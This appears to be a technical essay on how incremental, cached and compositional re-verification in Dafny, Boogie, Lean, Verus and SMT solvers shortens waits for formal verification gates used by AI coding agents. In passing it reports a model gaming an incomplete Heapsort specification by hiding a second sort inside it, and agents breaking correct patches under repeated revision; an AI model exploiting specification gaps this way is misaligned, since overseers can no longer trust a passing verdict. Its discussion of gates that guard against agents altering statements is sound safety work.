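# Incremental, cached and compositional re-verification: how far it shortens the wait for a formal verdict

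## What a formal gate does and where its time goes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or a mathematical argument meets a precise written specification. A test runs a program on a few inputs, whereas a proof covers every input the specification allows. A formal gate requires such a proof before anyone merges a program or relies on a theorem. An automatic verifier checks the work against its specification, and the gate accepts it only if the check succeeds. The verifier returns a verdict of proved, refuted or undecided. An undecided verdict often means that the verifier ran out of time.

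AI systems have made the speed of these gates matter more. A system that writes code or proofs typically submits a revision, receives the verifier's errors and submits another, and it can't tell whether the new revision is any good until the next verdict arrives. The wait from submission to verdict is the time-to-verdict. Many revisions change little, so the verifier repeats much of its earlier work in each round. Incremental checking (redoing only what an edit affects), caching (storing old results) and compositional checking (treating the parts of a program separately) are all meant to avoid that repetition without accepting anything a full check would reject.

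### One function, four revisions

Suppose an AI model has to write a function that returns the largest number in an array. The function's specification is a contract. The precondition requires the array to be non-empty, and the postcondition requires the result to be in the array and no element to exceed it.

The model's first revision starts its running maximum at zero. The verifier refutes it because, on an array holding only −3, the function returns 0, which is not in the array. The second revision starts from the first element, but its loop runs one step too far and reads past the end of the array, so the verifier refutes it too. The third revision is correct but does not pass. Its verdict is undecided because the model has not supplied a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every round of the loop. A typical verifier needs one because it cannot check a loop round by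 round when the number of rounds is unknown. In the fourth revision, the model adds the invariant that the running maximum is among the elements visited so far and that none of them exceeds it. The verifier then proves the contract, and the gate accepts the function.

If this function belongs to a program with several hundred others, a gate that checks everything on every run has now proved those others four times, with the same result each time.

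Loops of more than four rounds are common. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a program together with its proof, receives the error messages and tries again until the proof succeeds or the budget runs out. For a fixed number of model calls, split between fresh attempts and further turns within an attempt, the best limit was between 6 and 16 turns per attempt. A gate also has to keep checking revisions after one has passed. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), a study of code-repairing agents, reports that agents made to keep revising sometimes broke a patch that had been correct.

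A formal verdict shows only that code meets its specification, so reaching the verdict faster doesn't fix an incomplete specification. When Gloeckle and colleagues had a model write and verify Heapsort, a sorting algorithm, the specification of one subroutine omitted which part of the array the subroutine leaves unchanged. The model completed the proof by putting a second, slower sorting algorithm inside Heapsort. The proof was valid because the output was sorted, and it took a human reader to notice the second algorithm.

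The broader argument for gates comes from AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that a powerful AI system should have no direct access to the world, and that a verifier should approve any output first. The verifier uses a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable, and a world model, which describes mathematically what effects an output would have. It produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm. One of the paper's examples is translating a program from C to Rust. The specification requires the two programs to be equivalent and the new one to be free of certain vulnerabilities. The world model needs only constraints on the inputs and assumptions about an attacker, which makes code one of the easier places to try the idea.

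ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, uses "gatekeeper" for an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents by such means. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of the ARIA programme's thesis, Ammann judged that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training models to building verification tools. Ammann wants those tools to check new facts without rechecking all the stored ones, and to be fast enough for "agent-paced iteration".

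Mitchell and Shaaban (2025), in *Position*, propose moving the verifier much closer to everyday programming with a "side-car" that runs beside a coding model. It turns what the developer wants into specifications, checks the code against them as it changes, and feeds failures back. Their prototype attaches to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through hooks that run when code changes. They name speed as a central difficulty, since checking has to keep up with development, and suggest concentrating on core components and preferring light analyses. These measures shorten the wait by checking less, whereas reusing earlier verification results, where it works, shortens it without reducing coverage.

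### Three kinds of checker

The verifier in the example above was an SMT-based program verifier, of which Dafny is a well-known case. It takes in a program together with its contracts and loop invariants. Its logic rests on statements of the form {P} C {Q}, meaning that if P holds before command C runs, then Q holds afterwards. The rule for loops shows why the third revision stalled:

If {I and B} C {I}, then {I} while B do C {I and not B}.

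Here B is the loop condition and I is the invariant. After the loop ends, the verifier can assume only that I is true and B is false. It applies such rules throughout the program to produce verification conditions, logical formulas whose validity implies that the code meets its contract. It then passes the negation of each condition to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas over integers, arrays and similar theories can be satisfied. If the negation can't be satisfied, the condition is valid. If it can, the solver has found a candidate counterexample, which may expose a real error or only a missing invariant. The solver may also stop without an answer. Gloeckle and colleagues complain that such failures offer little guidance on what to change.

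A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, takes a statement and a proof written by a person or a model. It first expands the written proof into a complete formal object, a step called elaboration. A small trusted program, the kernel, then accepts or rejects that object. The output is either acceptance or an error message with a location. Showing that a statement is false requires a proof of its negation, not just a rejected proof. Most of the models that Gloeckle and colleagues tested produced such proofs, showing that no program could satisfy 12 of the specifications in a standard benchmark.

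A gate built on a proof assistant has to check more than whether the kernel accepts a proof. *Choir* (Qi and Weber, 2026) describes a gate for projects in which strangers' AI agents contribute proofs. The gate rebuilds every new or updated contribution from source and checks that the agent has not changed the published statement. It also rejects new axioms, and it rejects unfinished proofs unless the worker has declared a partial result.

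Static analysers require less of their users, since they take ordinary source code, often with no contracts, and look for fixed classes of defect such as a possible null-pointer access. They return a list of warnings with locations. A warning may be a false alarm, and an empty list proves that the code has no defects of that class only if the analyser is designed to miss none. Mitchell and Shaaban's prototype is similarly lightweight. If a model adds the status "cancelled" to an ordering system and one function has no case for it, the program would normally still compile and silently do the wrong thing. The side-car inserts a guard that makes the missing case a compile-time error.

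### From submission to verdict

Time-to-verdict has four parts. A revision first waits for a free machine. The checker then starts up, which includes loading the libraries the work depends on. Next, it checks the revision. Finally, the gate turns the result into a report and delivers it.

Start-up can take far longer than the rest of a gate's work. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that decides which human reviews of Lean statements remain valid after a patch. On the cluster used for the tests, the first elaboration of a file that imports Mathlib, Lean's large mathematics library, took a median of 13.5 seconds. Once the tool had indexed both revisions, comparing them took 10 milliseconds. The tool keeps a Lean process running, so the 13.5-second delay occurs only once per file and session. A gate that restarted Lean for every revision would repeat the delay each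 time.

Reporting usually takes little time, but it is part of the loop. Che and colleagues had an AI agent repair missing proofs, once in a single round and once with the gate's report fed back for up to three rounds. With the feedback, it repaired 37 of 41 small examples instead of 34, and 7 of 31 tasks on Mathlib files instead of 4. Developers also need the report promptly, since they tend to ignore warnings that arrive late.

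A simple model captures what reuse can and cannot do to the wait:

T = S + aF

The time-to-verdict is T = S + aF, where S is the fixed start-up time, F is the time for checking everything, and a is the share of that checking time which an edit affects. S can include queueing and reporting where they are roughly constant. Without reuse, a is always 1 and the wait is S + F, so the speed-up from reuse is (S + F)/(S + aF). The speed-up cannot exceed (S + F)/S, because S remains even when an edit affects nothing. Since a is a share of time rather than of lines of code, changing a single character in a function that accounts for half of F may make a equal to 0.5.

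In a hypothetical project with S = 20 seconds, F = 600 seconds and a = 0.02, a full check takes 620 seconds and a check with reuse takes 20 + 12 = 32 seconds, which is about 19 times faster. Even if nothing had to be rechecked, the start-up time S would limit the speedup to 31 times. Halving S would shorten the 32-second wait to 22 seconds, while halving a would shorten it to 26.

Few projects have edits of uniform size, however. Suppose that one revision in twenty changes something on which everything else depends. The mean wait is then 0.95 × 32 + 0.05 × 620 = 61.4 seconds, almost double the 32 seconds for a small edit, and the rare full checks contribute 31 seconds of it. The slowest verdicts still take 620 seconds, as they would without reuse. An agent that needs 16 turns would wait 2 hours and 45 minutes for its verdicts without reuse, and about 16 minutes on average with it. If the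 large edits fall at random, 56 per cent of these 16-turn sessions will include at least one ten-minute wait, which the average does not show.

Parallelism also shortens the wait, but it does so by spreading the same work over more processors, whereas reuse removes work. In the hypothetical project, ten processors could cut the 600 seconds of checking to 60 at best, for a total wait of 80 seconds. They would still use 600 processor-seconds, while reuse needs only 12. The gain from parallelism is also limited by the longest piece of work that can't be divided. If a single such proof takes 100 seconds, the wait is at least 120 seconds, however many processors are available. The two methods combine well, and parallelism helps most on the large edits where reuse fails.

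For this reason, Gloeckle and colleagues track compute, the total work done, separately from latency, the work along the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. In one experiment, they launched up to eight AI provers per goal in waves of one, one, two and four. Because the first prover succeeded on many goals, the waves used nearly as little compute as running the provers one at a time, while latency stayed close to that of running all eight at once.

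### When an old verdict stands

All reuse relies on the rule that an old verdict stands if nothing it depended on has changed. If a dependency has changed, the old verdict may still be right, but the gate has to check again.

Some gates do not reuse earlier results. *SemaPLC* (2026) describes a system that generates code for industrial controllers. In its gate, any change to the implementation voids every earlier verdict, and each check allows at most two repair attempts. Choir's gate rebuilds each contribution in a fresh checkout. This is a cold run, which starts with nothing stored, whereas a warm run uses earlier results or a checker that is already loaded. With anonymous contributors, the extra time for cold runs is defensible, since a stored result is one more thing to trust. *Assay* (2026) allows some reuse for looser kinds of evidence, such as passing tests. Its gate marks a claim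 as stale when the code beneath it changes, and blocks merges that rely on stale claims.

To apply the rule mechanically, a gate needs a cache key, which is a hash (a short digest computed from data) under which the gate stores a result. Before checking a function, the gate computes the key from the function and its dependencies. If the key is already in the store, the gate returns the old verdict. Otherwise, it runs the check and stores the new one. The key should cover everything the result depended on, including the version of the checker.

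Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so the key has to follow them. Che and colleagues do this for review decisions rather than proofs, but the construction carries over. For a declaration d, which may be a definition or a theorem, they compute

key(d) = hash(print(d), all pairs (u, key(u)) with u in deps(d))

Here print(d) is a fingerprint of the declaration on its own, and deps(d) contains the other declarations in the project on which its statement depends. Because each key contains the keys of its dependencies, changing a declaration also changes the key of every declaration that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In the running example, rewriting a function that confines a number to an interval changes the keys of two theorems about exam-style scores. Neither theorem names the function, but the definition of a score uses it. A cache of proofs would also have to track the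 lemmas used inside each proof.

Comparing source text is a poor way to tell which reviews are still valid. In a test on 229 pairs of successive Mathlib revisions, with an artificial review attached to every theorem, 118 of the 12,898 reviews depended on something that had changed. Comparing only the text of each theorem's statement missed 78 of those 118. Discarding every review in an edited file caught all 118 but also discarded the other 12,780, which were still valid.

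If the gate follows such keys strictly, a small edit can make it rebuild a whole project. Early cutoff limits this by stopping the rebuild at any changed component whose interface has stayed the same. When the AI model in the first example corrected its loop, the function's body changed but its contract did not. The function's callers rely only on the contract, so their verdicts still hold and the gate rechecks only that function. If the model had weakened the postcondition instead, the gate would have had to check every caller again.

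The term "early cutoff" comes from build systems, the tools that recompile software after an edit. Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones (2020) list it among the properties on which such systems differ, and Make, the classic Unix tool, lacks it. Che and colleagues' gate has a version of it for mathematics. When a definition's fingerprint changes, the gate uses Lean's kernel to check whether the old and new forms are equal by unfolding and computation. If the kernel confirms this within a fixed limit, the gate keeps the old fingerprint, and nothing that depends on the definition needs rechecking. A timeout counts as a change. Across the 229 revision pairs, this step kept 21 declarations from being treated as changed.

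## Checking functions separately and caching each verdict

The early cutoff in the array example works because a verifier such as Dafny checks a call to a function without examining the function's body. When code calls the maximum function, Dafny proves the precondition at the call and assumes the postcondition afterwards. It checks the body against the same contract separately. This is called modular verification, and it makes per-function caching possible because the verdict on a function depends only on its own text and the few other parts of the program that its proof may use.

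Modular verification requires somebody to write the contracts. If a contract leaves out a fact that a caller needs, the caller's proof fails until somebody strengthens the contract. Strengthening a contract is therefore a routine edit, and a cache that handles it badly will be slow in ordinary use.

### Checksums for contracts and bodies

Dafny translates programs into the language of Boogie, a verification engine that several other verifiers also use. Boogie generates the verification conditions and sends them to an SMT solver, typically Z3. Dafny's executable code is written as methods, and each method becomes three pieces of Boogie code. A procedure holds the contract. An implementation holds the body, together with the obligation to meet that contract. A second implementation checks that the contract itself is well formed, for instance that it never divides by zero. Boogie checks each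 implementation separately.

Leino and Wüstholz (2014), in *The Dafny Integrated Development Environment*, describe a cache at this level, which other verifiers built on Boogie can use too. With the cache, Boogie accepts a stream of revisions instead of a single program, and it works with two checksums for each piece. The entity checksum is a hash of the parts of Dafny's syntax tree from which the piece comes. The tree leaves out comments and spacing, so editing a comment does not change the checksum. The dependency checksum also covers whatever the piece relies on:

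dep(x) = hash(entity(x), dep(y) for every y that x uses directly)

Boogie uses an implementation's dependency checksum as its cache key and stores any error messages with the verdict. It computes the checksum recursively, as Che and colleagues do with their keys for reviews of Lean statements. Boogie's dependency chains are shorter, though, because an implementation that calls a procedure depends on the procedure's contract, not its body.

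Leino and Wüstholz (2015) give a small example in *Fine-Grained Caching of Verification Results*. A procedure, abs, is meant to compute absolute values, and a second procedure, main, calls it. Boogie has to check both bodies, and both depend on the contract of abs, which the body of abs must satisfy and the body of main relies on. If a programmer corrects the body of abs but leaves the contract alone, only the checksums of that body change, so Boogie checks it again and returns the stored verdict for main. If the programmer strengthens the postcondition of abs instead, the checksum of the contract changes, and with it the dependency checksums of both bodies, so Boogie checks both again. At one point Leino and Wüstholz write that a changed specification may invalidate the results of a procedure's "callees". Their example shows that they mean its callers, because a procedure's proof doesn't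 use the contracts of the code that calls it.

If other code called main, the verdicts for that code would remain valid after both edits, because the contract of main has not changed. For methods, then, an edit to a contract normally affects only the direct callers. Suppose the hypothetical project with 600 seconds of checking consists of 300 methods that take two seconds each. Rechecking after an edit to one body then takes 2 seconds, and rechecking after an edit to a contract with 12 callers takes 26 seconds, because the method and all its callers must be checked again.

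When an edit affects several methods, Boogie uses the same checksums to decide which to check first. It returns the verdicts it can look up, then checks implementations that are new to the cache, then those whose own text has changed, and finally those where only a dependency has changed. Leino and Wüstholz chose this order because users want to see the effect of what they have just written. In a gate, the order doesn't speed up acceptance of a correct revision, which has to wait for the last verdict. But if a revision has an error near the edit, an agent that receives that error first can start on the next revision without waiting for the remaining checks.

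### Why changes to Dafny functions spread further

Unlike a method, a function in Dafny is a mathematical definition, usually one that specifications mention, such as a predicate stating that an array is sorted. According to Dafny's guide to verification performance, the verifier can by default use the body of a function wherever it is called, along with the bodies of any functions that body calls. (For a recursive function, it unfolds the definition only one or two levels.) The body of a function is therefore part of its interface. If function A calls B and B calls C, a proof about A may have used the definition of C, so after an edit to C the verifier must recheck everything that uses A, B or C, with no early cutoff along that chain.

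The effect appears in three revisions of a tiny program from Leino and Wüstholz's first paper. In the first revision, method Foo has an empty body and a contract that guarantees P, a predicate defined as true, and method Bar does nothing. In the second, Bar calls Foo, and Dafny rechecks only Bar. In the third, P is redefined as false. Neither method has changed, but Foo's contract uses P and Bar relies on that contract, so Dafny rechecks everything.

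In the third revision, Foo now fails because its empty body cannot establish its postcondition, which is false. Bar passes, and would pass whatever its own contract was, because the verifier assumes that false postcondition after the call, and anything follows from a falsehood. A modular verdict on a caller holds only if the methods it calls meet their contracts, so a gate has to require a successful verdict for all of them. A command-line run can miss some of these methods because, as Dafny's manual warns, the tool by default verifies only the files that the user lists. A failure in an unlisted file may then hide a failure in a listed one.

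Programmers can make a function behave more like a method by declaring it opaque, which hides its body until a proof explicitly reveals it. Dafny's guide recommends this because irrelevant facts slow the solver down. In the guide's small example about web addresses, making two definitions opaque reduced the solver's work modestly, from 87,755 to 83,911 resource units, Z3's deterministic measure of effort. Caching could benefit more, because callers would no longer depend on the hidden body, provided that the dependency checksums take opacity into account.

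### Reusing verdicts inside a changed method

The 2014 cache stores one verdict per implementation, so after a one-line edit to a long method, the solver has to check the whole method again. People who are stuck on a proof tend to keep editing one branch or one loop, and every attempt repeats the checks on the code around it. In their 2015 paper, Leino and Wüstholz therefore store verdicts for individual checks within a body.

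Boogie first simplifies the body. It turns the precondition into an assumption at the start and the postcondition into an assertion at the end. It also cuts every loop, letting the invariant stand in for all earlier rounds, which leaves code without cycles. After this, only two kinds of statement need a proof: assertions, and calls whose preconditions have to hold. Boogie then computes a checksum for each statement:

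sum(s) = hash(print(s), sum(t) for every t that precedes s in the control flow)

If the statement mentions a function, the hash also includes that function's dependency checksum. If a check's checksum matches one from the previous revision, the code leading up to that check is the same.

The formula covers every preceding statement, even those that don't affect the check. Leino and Wüstholz accepted this imprecision to keep the overhead small. An edit near the end of a method therefore leaves most stored verdicts usable, but an edit to the first line invalidates all those below it.

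Their running example is a procedure that computes greatest common divisors. In the first revision, Boogie reports that the body may not establish the postcondition 0 ≤ r, where r is the result, and that an assertion partway through fails. The programmer then adds a missing else branch that sets r to the input x. Three of the five checks in the body keep their checksums: two calls whose preconditions held, and the failed assertion. Boogie repeats the stored assertion error immediately and sends only the other two checks to the solver, which now proves both.

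When a check has passed before, Boogie keeps it and inserts the statement "assume P" just before the statement that asserts P. The solver then only has to prove P from P, which takes almost no work.

Changed contracts need more care, because the code around a call may be identical while the facts available after the call are different. In the example, the programmer now repairs the failed assertion by strengthening the postcondition from 0 ≤ r to 1 ≤ r. For each affected call, Boogie introduces an assumption variable. This is a Boolean, here named a, that records whether the call returned in a state which the old contract allowed. In outline, the instrumented code looks like this:

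```
a := true
r := gcd(...)             // new contract: 1 <= r
a := a and (0 <= r)       // old contract
assume (a implies P)      // P passed in the previous revision
assert P
```

When a check comes after several such calls, Boogie inserts "assume A implies P", where A is the conjunction of all the assumption variables that can affect the check.

Inserting "A implies P" is sound because the earlier proof established P for every state that can arise at that point when the calls obey their old contracts. If A is true in a state, the calls obeyed those contracts, so the earlier proof covers that state. If A is false, "A implies P" is trivially true and doesn't help the solver, which must prove P for that state from scratch.

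In the example, 1 ≤ r implies 0 ≤ r, so the variable a is true in every state and the solver discharges the old checks without repeating their proofs. The same holds whenever a programmer only strengthens a postcondition, because the new postcondition implies the old one. Boogie still has to generate the callers' verification conditions again, and the solver has to derive the old postcondition from the new one, which is immediate when the change only adds a clause to an existing contract. With the 2014 cache alone, the solver would have checked every caller in full.

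When a postcondition is weakened, the solver can still reuse some of its earlier work. If the contract went back from 1 ≤ r to 0 ≤ r, `a` would be false only when r is zero, so the solver would have to redo the later checks only for that case. If a caller continues only when r is positive, the solver would not have to redo them at all.

Stored failures are harder to reuse than stored successes. A check that failed under the old contract may well pass under a stronger one, and programmers often strengthen contracts for that reason. Boogie therefore reuses a stored error only when no assumption variable affects the check.

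Boogie must also be able to express the old contract in the new program. It cannot do so if a function that the contract depends on has changed its definition or disappeared. In that case Boogie sets a to false, and the solver redoes every later check that the call can affect. An edit to a widely used predicate therefore causes a lot of rechecking at both levels of caching. A change to the list of global variables that a procedure may modify causes less. Boogie saves the value of each newly listed variable before the call, and a stays true only if the call leaves that value unchanged.

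The scheme handles new loop invariants poorly, which matters for AI agents. The fourth revision of the array function only added an invariant. Boogie checks an invariant before the loop and assumes it at the start of each iteration, so by the formula above, a new invariant changes the checksum of every statement in the loop and after it, and none of the checks there can reuse a verdict. Leino and Wüstholz left changed invariants and preconditions to future work, though they expected that assumption variables could handle them much as those variables handle calls.

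### Eight recorded sessions

To measure the two caches, Leino and Wüstholz recorded eight sessions of experts doing their regular work in Dafny's editor. This work included extending, maintaining and refactoring programs of several hundred lines. The editor runs the verifier in the background as the user types, so revisions accumulate quickly, with as many as 255 in one session.

The basic cache made the verifier more than ten times faster in many of the sessions. In one session that Leino and Wüstholz examined closely, most revisions required fresh checks of only two implementations, both from the same method. Caching improved response times more than running several solvers in parallel did. The speedup from parallelism is most noticeable when a user has just opened a file and the cache is still empty.

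Reuse within methods made the sessions a further 17 per cent faster on average, and 42 per cent faster in the best case. The basic cache handles a change to a function badly. One such edit forced Boogie to check 11 implementations again, but the finer cache marked 400 of the 971 checks as fully verified and cut the time from 28 seconds to 14. The share of checks that a cache can skip is still a poor guide to the time it will save. In another session, the finer cache marked many checks but saved almost no time. Leino and Wüstholz suspect that a single hard check, which the cache could not mark, took up most of the running time.

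The caches also changed some verdicts. Dafny's default limit at the time was 10 seconds per implementation, and a check that exceeded it remained undecided. Basic caching avoided most of these timeouts, and the finer cache reduced the remaining timeouts by a further 17 to 100 per cent, because the solver had fewer checks to work on. A warm run may therefore prove a revision that a cold run would leave undecided. A gate that uses warm runs during development and a cold run for confirmation has to plan for such disagreements.

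At first, a small edit to a program could change many of the names that Dafny's translator generates for auxiliary variables, so the checksums differed even for code whose meaning was the same. Performance improved significantly once the translation took account of this. Any cache whose keys come from machine-generated code can have the same problem.

The tenfold speed-up probably overstates what an AI gate would gain. Edits made by hand often change a single line, whereas a model may rewrite several methods and their contracts at once. The editor's verifier also keeps running between revisions and retains its earlier results, while many gates start a new process each time. Still, users told Leino and Wüstholz that caching was the most useful of the editor's new features. They valued it most when they were stuck and trying many small variations, much as an agent does when repairing a failing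 proof.

### Reuse based on the syntax tree

Boogie's basic cache uses the boundaries between methods, which the programmer sets in advance. Bianculli, Filieri and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties*, use the program's syntax tree instead. Their tool verifies programs in KernelC, a subset of C, against specifications in matching logic. This logic supports both proofs from contracts and symbolic execution, which runs the program on symbols that stand for many possible inputs.

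The tool stores verification information at every node of the syntax tree, computed only from the nodes beneath it. After an edit, it reparses the changed stretch of code, fits the new subtree into the old tree, and recomputes the nodes on the path up to the root, leaving the other branches unchanged. Reparsing only the changed stretch requires a grammar that allows parsing to begin at any point in the text. Operator precedence grammars allow this, unlike the grammars that compilers traditionally use.

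Contracts are optional in this approach, but they greatly affect how much the tool can reuse. If a function has no contract, a proof about its caller has to execute the function's body. In the paper's list-sorting program, the function min has a contract, but the helper it calls, swap, has none. If someone corrects a missing null check in swap, the tool has to revisit the proof of min, because that proof executes swap's code.

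Bianculli and colleagues compared incremental checks with checks from scratch on five groups of programs:

| Programs | Lines | Contracts | Mean full check | Mean incremental check | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny single functions | 6–10 | yes | 61 ms | 52 ms | 1.19 |
| Seven independent functions in one file | 54 | yes | 1,127 ms | 49 ms | 22.99 |
| The same, plus a function that calls all seven | 60 | yes | 1,188 ms | 221 ms | 5.38 |
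| Avionics program | 180 | no | 14.1 s | 11.1 s | 1.27 |
| Red-black trees, four edits | 434–450 | no | 640–2,416 s | 90–1,612 s | 1.28–24.81 |

Some of these figures conflict with the paper's text. For the seven independent functions, Bianculli and colleagues report an average speed-up of about 15 in their discussion, but the mean times they list give 23. For the version in which one function calls all the others, they report 4.69, but the listed times give 5.38. By either set of figures, incremental checking was many times faster when the functions were independent and several times faster when they were connected.

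The tiny programs gained little because almost any edit affected most of the code. For the seven independent functions, the speed-up varied widely around the average, depending on which function was edited. When the edit was in one of six easy functions, the incremental check was between 36 and 141 times faster. When it was in the seventh, whose arithmetic was hard for the solver, the speed-up was only 1.44. That function accounted for most of the checking time, so little time could be saved when it had to be rechecked. Leino and Wüstholz met the same obstacle in their session without a speed-up. Many of the random edits to the hard function also introduced an error that the tool found quickly, which shortened the full check too.

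In the avionics program, the tool had no contracts to stop at and essentially executed the program from beginning to end. For several edits, incremental checking saved almost no time. One of them altered the program's state less than 1 per cent of the way through the run, so the tool had to re-execute nearly everything after it. The edits that did benefit were mostly ones that introduced an error. One of these took 1.1 seconds to refute from scratch and 0.1 seconds incrementally.

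Without contracts, the time saved depends heavily on which function is edited, as the red-black tree programs, which keep records sorted, show. After a loop was replaced with recursion in the function that finds the smallest element, the check time fell from 2,249 seconds to 90. After two functions that rotate parts of the tree were merged, it fell only from 2,416 seconds to 1,612. Tree operations call the rotation function constantly, and the tool had to execute the new version at every call. If the function had had a contract, those calls could have relied on the old postcondition.

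These results favour writing contracts, but they do not isolate the effect of contracts, because the programs with and without them also differ in size and complexity. The experiments used Z3 version 4.4 and Java 8, so they are probably several years older than the publication, which makes the ratios more informative than the absolute times. Supporting incremental checks did not make checks from scratch slow. The tool took 8.6 seconds in total to check 29 standard programs from scratch, compared with 12.3 seconds for an existing non-incremental verifier, although it was slower on most of the sorting programs.

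### What Dafny and Verus cache today

Dafny's editor and its command line differ in what they reuse. The Dafny 3.4.0 announcement lists an experimental caching feature for the editor that identifies which proofs need rechecking. According to Dafny's *RELEASE NOTES*, a later version also caches parsing in the editor, which shortens the work before verification in projects with many files. An older editor server, which has received no new features since 2022, starts every session with an empty cache. This kind of caching suits a long session with one program, but it helps less in continuous integration, which typically runs the verifier in a new process for each proposed change.

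For the command line, Ciobâcă, Mercas and colleagues, including Leino, write in *The Design of an Interactive Proof Mode for Dafny* (December 2025) that Dafny's verification chain does not support incremental compilation, and that adding incremental compilation or verification would require significant refactoring of Dafny's internals. A programmer who adds one helper assertion has to recompile the entire development to find out whether it helps.

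This is compatible with the 2014 and 2015 results. Boogie's cache can skip the solver's work on unchanged code, but Dafny first has to parse, type-check and translate the whole program to produce the checksums. In T = S + aF, the cache reduces a but not S, which includes this preparation. The design of a gate that runs Dafny from the command line should allow time for full checks unless the gate has its own way to reuse results.

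Ciobâcă and colleagues avoid a full run of Dafny while the user works on one failing check. Their prototype extracts the failing proof obligation from Dafny's output, along with the thousand or so axioms that accompany it. The user then tries proof steps directly against Z3, with a time limit as low as one second. When the proof is complete, the tool prints it as Dafny code for the user to paste into the program. So far it handles only Booleans, integers and arithmetic. An AI agent could work the same way, making many quick attempts at one obligation and submitting the whole program only after an attempt succeeds. The final verdict would still require a normal run of Dafny.

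Dafny's command line does offer ways to check less. Since version 4.10.0, users have been able to restrict verification to a range of lines. Dafny can also treat one project as a library for another, and it verifies the library too unless the user passes an option to skip it. These options limit what Dafny checks but don't record what has already passed, so users have to know which other proofs an edit affects. They are safe for a gate only when combined with a dependency analysis or a later full check.

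Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, has a documented but coarser form of reuse on the command line. It works by crate, the package of code that Rust's compiler processes as a whole. According to the Verus guide, the command "cargo verus verify" stores a .vir file beside each compiled library. Cargo, Rust's standard build tool, detects when these files change and has Verus recheck the crates that depend on them. Unchanged crates keep their verdicts.

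A .vir file works much like a contract for a whole crate. According to a design note for Verus, the file contains only the items that the crate exports and leaves out the bodies of specification functions that are not public. Other crates therefore get little beyond what their own proofs require.

The crate is the smallest unit of reuse the guide describes, so the wait after an edit depends on how the project is divided into crates. If the hypothetical 600 seconds of checking all belonged to one crate, changing a single function body would mean repeating all 600. If programmers split the code into ten equal crates, the same edit would take 60 seconds to re-check, plus the time for any crates that depend on the changed one. Edits to crates near the bottom of the dependency graph would still cause long waits, because so much of the code depends on them.

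Verus also has a faster command, "cargo verus focus", which checks the selected crates and skips the proofs of their dependencies. It stores its results in a separate directory so that a later full check does not treat them as complete. The guide recommends running the full "verify" command before committing a change. An agent could likewise run "focus" between attempts, while the gate runs "verify".

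In continuous integration, Verus can reuse results only if the system preserves Cargo's target directory between runs. Running "cargo clean" deletes all the stored verification files, and a fresh checkout on a new machine starts without them. Verus can therefore reuse results on a developer's computer but start from scratch in continuous integration, even when the commands are the same.

A project whose verifier lacks a cache can add one from outside. A 2019 talk at the University of Twente presented SplitVerify, a 752-line preprocessor for verifiers such as VerCors and OpenJML, which check Java programs. It slices a file into smaller files that the verifier can check independently, runs the verifier on them in parallel and caches the results. It removes differences in comments and spacing first, so that more slices match earlier ones. A similar wrapper around Dafny would avoid refactoring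 Dafny itself, but it would have to reproduce Dafny's dependency rules exactly, including the visibility of function bodies. If its cache key omitted a definition that a proof depends on, the wrapper could return "proved" for code that no longer meets its contract. Omitting a needed definition from a slice is less serious, because the slice would usually just fail to verify.

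## Reusing SMT solver work between queries

When a checksum has changed, Boogie sends the check to its SMT solver again, but earlier work can still reduce the solving time. A solver that is still running can reuse facts it has already derived. A file or server that stores past answers can return the verdict if the new query is identical to an earlier one. A record of the facts used in an earlier proof can make the next proof of the same check much faster.

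### Keeping the solver running

Program verifiers usually send commands to solvers in SMT-LIB, a standard language. The verifier asserts formulas and then has the solver check whether they can all be true together. Since the verifier asserts the negation of a verification condition, "unsatisfiable" means the condition is proved, while "unknown" leaves it undecided.

Bembenek, Ballantyne and colleagues (2020), in *Making Incremental SMT Solving Work for Logic Programming Systems*, explain the options with two queries about the Boolean variables x, y and z:

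```
Query 1:  (x or y)   (not x or not z)   y       z
Query 2:  (x or y)   (not x or not z)   not y   z
```

The two queries differ only in the third formula. The first query is satisfiable and the second is not. In both, the first two formulas imply (y or not z): if x is false, the first formula requires y, and if x is true, the second rules out z. A solver that derives this during the first query can store it as a learned clause, a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold. The second query then needs almost no work, because "not y" and z contradict the learned clause.

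Solvers traditionally use a stack to keep such clauses. The command "push" marks a position on the stack, and "pop" removes everything asserted since the last mark and everything the solver derived from those assertions. To get from the first query to the second, the client pops the last two formulas and asserts "not y" and z. The learned clause survives because the formulas behind it are still on the stack. The solver loses z, even though both queries contain it, because z was above the formula that changed. A verifier that uses push and pop should therefore wait until the end to assert the parts that are most likely to change. This ordering doesn't help with an edit near the start of a long method, and Boogie's statement checksums have much the same limitation.

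Solving under assumptions avoids the problem of order. To store a clause C, the client creates a new Boolean variable a, called an activation literal, and asserts (not a or C). To use C in a query, it asks the solver to assume a. A query that leaves a out is unaffected by C, since the solver can satisfy the stored clause by making a false. To retire C for good, the client asserts "not a". Bembenek and colleagues trace the technique to work on SAT solvers, which handle purely Boolean formulas, in 2003. SMT-LIB has included a command for it since 2015. The two queries now look like this:

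```
store  (not a0 or x or y)
store  (not a1 or not x or not z)
store  (not a2 or y)
store  (not a3 or z)
check, assuming a0, a1, a2, a3      // satisfiable
store  (not a4 or not y)
check, assuming a0, a1, a3, a4      // unsatisfiable
```

All three shared formulas stay in the solver. Anything learned from them stays valid too, for a reason that the example makes visible. Solvers learn clauses mainly by resolution, a rule that combines (P or x) and (Q or not x) into (P or Q). Applied to the first two stored clauses, it gives

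(not a0 or not a1 or y or not z).

The learned clause includes the activation literals of the clauses it came from. The solver treats assumptions as temporary choices, not premises, so learned clauses follow from the stored clauses alone and remain valid when more are added. In the second query, a0, a1 and z are true and y is false. Every literal in the learned clause is therefore false, which gives the required contradiction.

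Suppose a revision replaces the formula (x or y). The client asserts "not a0" and stores the replacement under a new variable. The learned clause is then true because a0 is false, so it cannot influence any later answer, and nobody has to work out which learned clauses depended on the old formula.

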